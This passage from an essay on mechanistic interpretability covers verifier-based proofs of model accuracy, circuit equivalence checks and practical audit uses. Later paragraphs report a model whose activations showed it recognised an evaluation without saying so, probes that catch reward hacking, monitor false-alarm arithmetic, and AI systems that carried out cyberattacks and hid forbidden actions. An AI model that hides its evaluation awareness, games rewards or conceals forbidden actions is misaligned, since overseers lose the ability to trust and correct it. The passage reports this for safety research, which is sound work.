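An explanation of a model's internals can also help prove something about the original model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses explanations to shorten such proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the method as writing a verifier program V(θ, E) that takes the model's weights θ and an explanation E and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy over a stated distribution.

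The explanation lets the program take shortcuts, such as handling inputs together when the explanation shows that they affect the result in the same way. For anything the explanation doesn't cover, the program assumes the worst case. A poor explanation may therefore lead to a slow proof or a bound too low to be useful, but it can't make the bound false. Unlike a conclusion drawn from a replacement model, the bound applies to the model whose weights the program received.

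Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers with one attention layer and no MLP layers, trained to return the largest of K numbers. They found that proofs based on more understanding of the model needed less computation, and that the tightness of the bound helped measure how faithful an explanation was. Even for models this simple, they could not significantly shorten one part of the proof, and the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the models.

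Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of small, unstructured errors as a key obstacle. For example, suppose the explained part of a model favors the correct answer by 5 points, and ten unexplained parts can each change this margin by up to 0.6. Together, the ten parts could lower the margin by 6, so the program can't prove that the model gives the correct answer. If each part instead added or subtracted 0.6 at random, their combined effect would typically be about 1.9. They suggest that future work might use typical cases rather than worst cases. That could make the method practical for larger models, but it would give up the certainty that a universal claim needs.

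A bound on accuracy must also be extremely tight to rule out every error. If each input consists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. If these are all equally likely, only a bound above 99.999994 percent would prove that the model never makes a mistake.

Researchers can also try to prove that a circuit matches the complete model. A verifier searches a chosen domain of inputs for one on which their outputs differ. If it proves that there is none, the two are functionally equivalent in that domain. The researchers must specify what happens to the components outside the circuit, because setting them to zero can give a different result from setting them to their average values. The verifier must also be able to handle the complete model, which limits this approach to small networks or narrow domains. Somani's proof about a quotation circuit was similarly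 limited to a declared set of prompts.

### Uses that don't require a universal claim

Looking inside a model can be very useful for finding a mechanism, because one confirmed example is enough. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. When they used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was in an evaluation, although its written output did not mention this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked the findings with independent methods.

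Internal evidence can also refute a claim of absence that seems well supported by tests. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. It found that most of the training methods it tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, even though such models score worse on questions about it.

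Monitoring doesn't require a complete list of mechanisms either. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is reward hacking, or cheating to obtain a reward, as it works. If an agent cheats on 1 task in 1,000 and a monitor catches 90 percent of these cases, 1 task in 10,000 involves undetected cheating. If the monitor also flags 1 percent of honest tasks, reviewers will see about 11 false alarms for each case of cheating it catches. A company can decide whether that is worth the reviewers' time, although the detection rate may be lower for kinds of cheating that the developers haven't tested.

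Two research teams have moved toward uses like these. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress with experiments.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now puts more emphasis on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned behavior that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

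One reason is that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that AI systems have already carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know why the model acted as it did, and they can look for the cause without first listing everything else in the model.
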